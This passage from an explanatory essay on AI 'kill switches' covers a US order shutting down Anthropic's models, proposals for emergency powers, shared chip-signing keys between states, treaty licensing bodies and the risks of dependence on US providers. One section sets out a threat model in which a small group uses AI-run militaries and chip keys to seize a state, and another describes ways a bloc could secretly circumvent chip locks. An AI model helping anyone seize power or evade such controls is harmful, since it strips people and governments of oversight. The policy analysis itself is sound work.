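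There was some reason to suspect a political motive. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. None of this shows that the security concern was false. But the government hadn't stated a standard or published its evidence, so outsiders had little way to judge whether it had acted fairly.

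Representative Ted Lieu argues in an opinion article that the same episode instead shows why officials need a proper emergency power. He writes that the federal government had to improvise with a trade law that had no risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown, and that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." ControlAI adds that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act.

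Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. The figures suggest public support for action on AI, but they don't show whom the public would trust with the power to stop AI systems.

Lieu and the critics of the June order agree on a lot. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece against the shutdown, asks who may use such a switch and on what evidence, and calls export control the "least answerable instrument" the government had. Rasser wants a standard way to evaluate security risks and remedies that fit the problem. Only days before the order, even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block dangerous models, according to Rozenshtein. Amodei wanted outside assessments and protection against political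 favouritism.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, proposes written notice, a chance to respond and fix the problem, fixed deadlines and a right of appeal. It also points out that the conditions for switching a model back on remain unclear. If companies that disclose a weakness lose their product for an unknown period, they may disclose fewer weaknesses.

The harder question is whether the company should get a hearing before the shutdown or afterwards. If a model is already breaking into hospitals' computers, a week-long hearing could allow a great deal of harm. But officials have much less reason to act before hearing the company's side when they have known about a weakness for months. A good emergency power would therefore require urgency as well as danger, and would give the company a prompt hearing whenever the shutdown came first.

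### Keys shared between states

Under Aarne and Petrie's proposal for shared control, each major state or bloc would hold a key for signing the rules on the chips, and smaller states could share one. All the key holders would have to approve new rules, which would expire after perhaps three months. A majority could extend the existing rules if they couldn't agree on replacements.

Suppose three blocs hold the keys and one wants a lower cap on training after an accident. If either of the others refuses, the old cap stays, so the bloc most willing to take risks effectively sets the limit. When the rules are about to expire, any two blocs can extend them, so one bloc alone can't shut down everyone's chips. But two could refuse together and demand concessions from the third. Their own chips would shut down too, unless they had secretly found a way around the locks.

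Letting any one bloc extend the rules would remove that threat but make cheating easier. A bloc could publicly agree to a lower cap, then secretly extend the old rules for some of its own data centres, where the chips couldn't detect that newer rules existed. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each signing key inside a secure processor that numbers everything it signs, so that it couldn't issue two conflicting approvals, but they leave the details for further research.

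States could instead vote on new rules. If a rule needed 70 votes out of 100, a state with 31 votes could block it, but a state with 20 couldn't stop the others from passing a rule that slowed down the kind of chip it mostly used. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on enough votes for a veto.

A more confrontational proposal would let each bloc disable much of the others' AI computing. This is meant to give a state that is falling behind some bargaining power to persuade the leader to slow down or share its technology. The proposal meets the test of binding the key holders, because each depends on the others. But a bloc could also shut down another's data centres over an unrelated dispute about trade or territory.

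Would rival states keep to an agreement about AI? Aarne and Petrie compare cooperating with racing, where a race brings some chance *p* of a catastrophe that harms both sides. In a simplified version of their model, preserving the present balance of power is worth 1, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If the first side to break the agreement has a 75% chance of winning, breaking it is worth

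0.75 × 1.5 × (1 − *p*)

This falls below 1 when *p* is more than about 11%, close to the 10% in their paper. So even a fairly small risk of catastrophe could keep both sides in the agreement. But if a government thinks winning is worth three times the present balance, the risk would have to exceed 56%. The model assumes that the agreement works, and that a race would otherwise produce a clear winner.

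They conclude that an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable than shared rules built into the chips. If one side cheated, the other could stop complying at once, whereas locked chips might force it to keep complying while the cheater gained a lead. Verification also gives nobody a new power to shut down someone else's computers, so there is less to abuse. But it can't stop a chip whose owner ignores the agreement.

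### A treaty body that signs licences

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body set computing quotas and issue the chip licences. Licences could renew automatically in normal conditions, but the authority could refuse renewal if a chip had moved to a prohibited country, had links to a banned organisation or had come under new export controls. Refusals based on export controls could be a problem for an international body, because a country might be able to cut off chips elsewhere by changing its own export policy. Releasing a newly trained model could also require several parties to jointly approve its decryption.

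The proposal is modeled partly on nuclear inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have uncovered undeclared facilities in Iran. But North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and the system didn't stop it from getting nuclear weapons. The body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons has verified the destruction of virtually all declared stockpiles, but struggles with powerful or uncooperative governments. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a looser model, in which 42 states coordinate their export controls by consensus. It has no inspectors, and China isn't a member.

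None of these arrangements has the power that a licensing body would have. IAEA inspectors can report a violation, and the UN Security Council can then impose sanctions, but nobody at the agency can turn off a country's reactors. A body that signed chip licences could halt a country's data centres by not answering its licence requests. The precedents are good evidence that many states will accept inspection, but they don't show that states would accept a body with this power. The proposal explicitly doesn't assume that the political will exists.

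An international body might also be slow in an emergency. *Verification for International AI Governance* says only that verifying agreements to detect and respond to computing emergencies may be possible after five years of serious effort. ControlAI wants the infrastructure for an international kill switch, but this is one of the uses for which verification is least certain.

### Dependence on the United States

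The June order showed foreign customers how quickly they could lose an American AI model. CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies Europe, complains that there was no warning or transition period. It says the shutdown hurt people who used the models to defend computers and angered Europeans, while Chinese competitors gained ground.

In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis replies that the order may have reflected a real security concern or may have been disproportionate, but wasn't a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. This is plausible, since American customers lost the models too. But foreign customers can worry about dependence without suspecting hostility, because a German company that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it whatever Washington's motive.

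European rules can have the same effect on others. According to a 2025 summary in Lawfare, Christakis argued that EU regulations had effectively flipped a kill switch on Microsoft's services to Nayara, an Indian energy company. Christakis called for new international legal arrangements to prevent such disruptions. These might restrain governments that value their agreements, but a company could still lose its service while lawyers argued about a breach.

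Giving the buyer's government a key would offer more direct protection. If a licence from any one of several governments were enough, the buyer's government could keep local chips running after Washington refused. But it could also keep smuggled chips running, which the exporter would see as a loophole. If chips needed a licence from the local government alone, as in another of Aarne and Petrie's options, power over the owner would pass from foreign governments to the local one, and some owners, such as an opposition newspaper, might prefer to depend on Washington.

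Sharing the keys also wouldn't reassure a state that suspected a secret flaw in the chip's design. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They propose that rival blocs each supply a security processor, with the chip locking down if the processors disagree. They suggest that raising the cost of the security measures from, say, 5% to 10% needn't make the idea unworkable. The blocs would still need an enclosure that both trusted, perhaps made of several layers from different suppliers.

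### Could a few people use AI to seize a state?

A leader who tries to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Aarne and Petrie warn that if a country's military consists largely of AI systems, whoever controls those systems will effectively control the country. Chip licences could make this worse, because a small group with the signing keys could keep its own systems running while shutting down those of the courts, the press and its political opponents.

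The same hardware might also help prevent a takeover. Aarne and Petrie suggest that strong guarantees about who can command military AI could preserve the proper chain of command, including democratic civilian control. This works only if the people planning the takeover don't control the guarantees. If the head of government is the danger, a key held by that office won't protect against it. A court with a key might help if it could act before the takeover was complete. Foreign key holders would be harder for the plotters to control, but few countries would let foreigners disable their army. Aarne and Petrie don't settle who should hold the keys within a country, and they describe enforcement inside military systems as "quite speculative".

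Their protections against wider abuse are more developed. They would limit an agreement to real threats to international security, and put the locks only in specialised AI chips, never in people's personal devices. National laws or constitutions could prohibit other uses. The minimum of work that no authority could block might also include running certain approved models. If engineers could build this guarantee into the chip, a new government would find it harder to withdraw than a promise in law.

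Aarne and Petrie also argue that governments will impose some kind of oversight anyway if they come to believe AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Shared hardware could make that oversight more private, open and multilateral. This is a good reason to prefer shared keys to one government's unpublished orders, but a weaker reason to install the locks before anyone has agreed who will hold the keys. A government that got the keys first might not want to share them.
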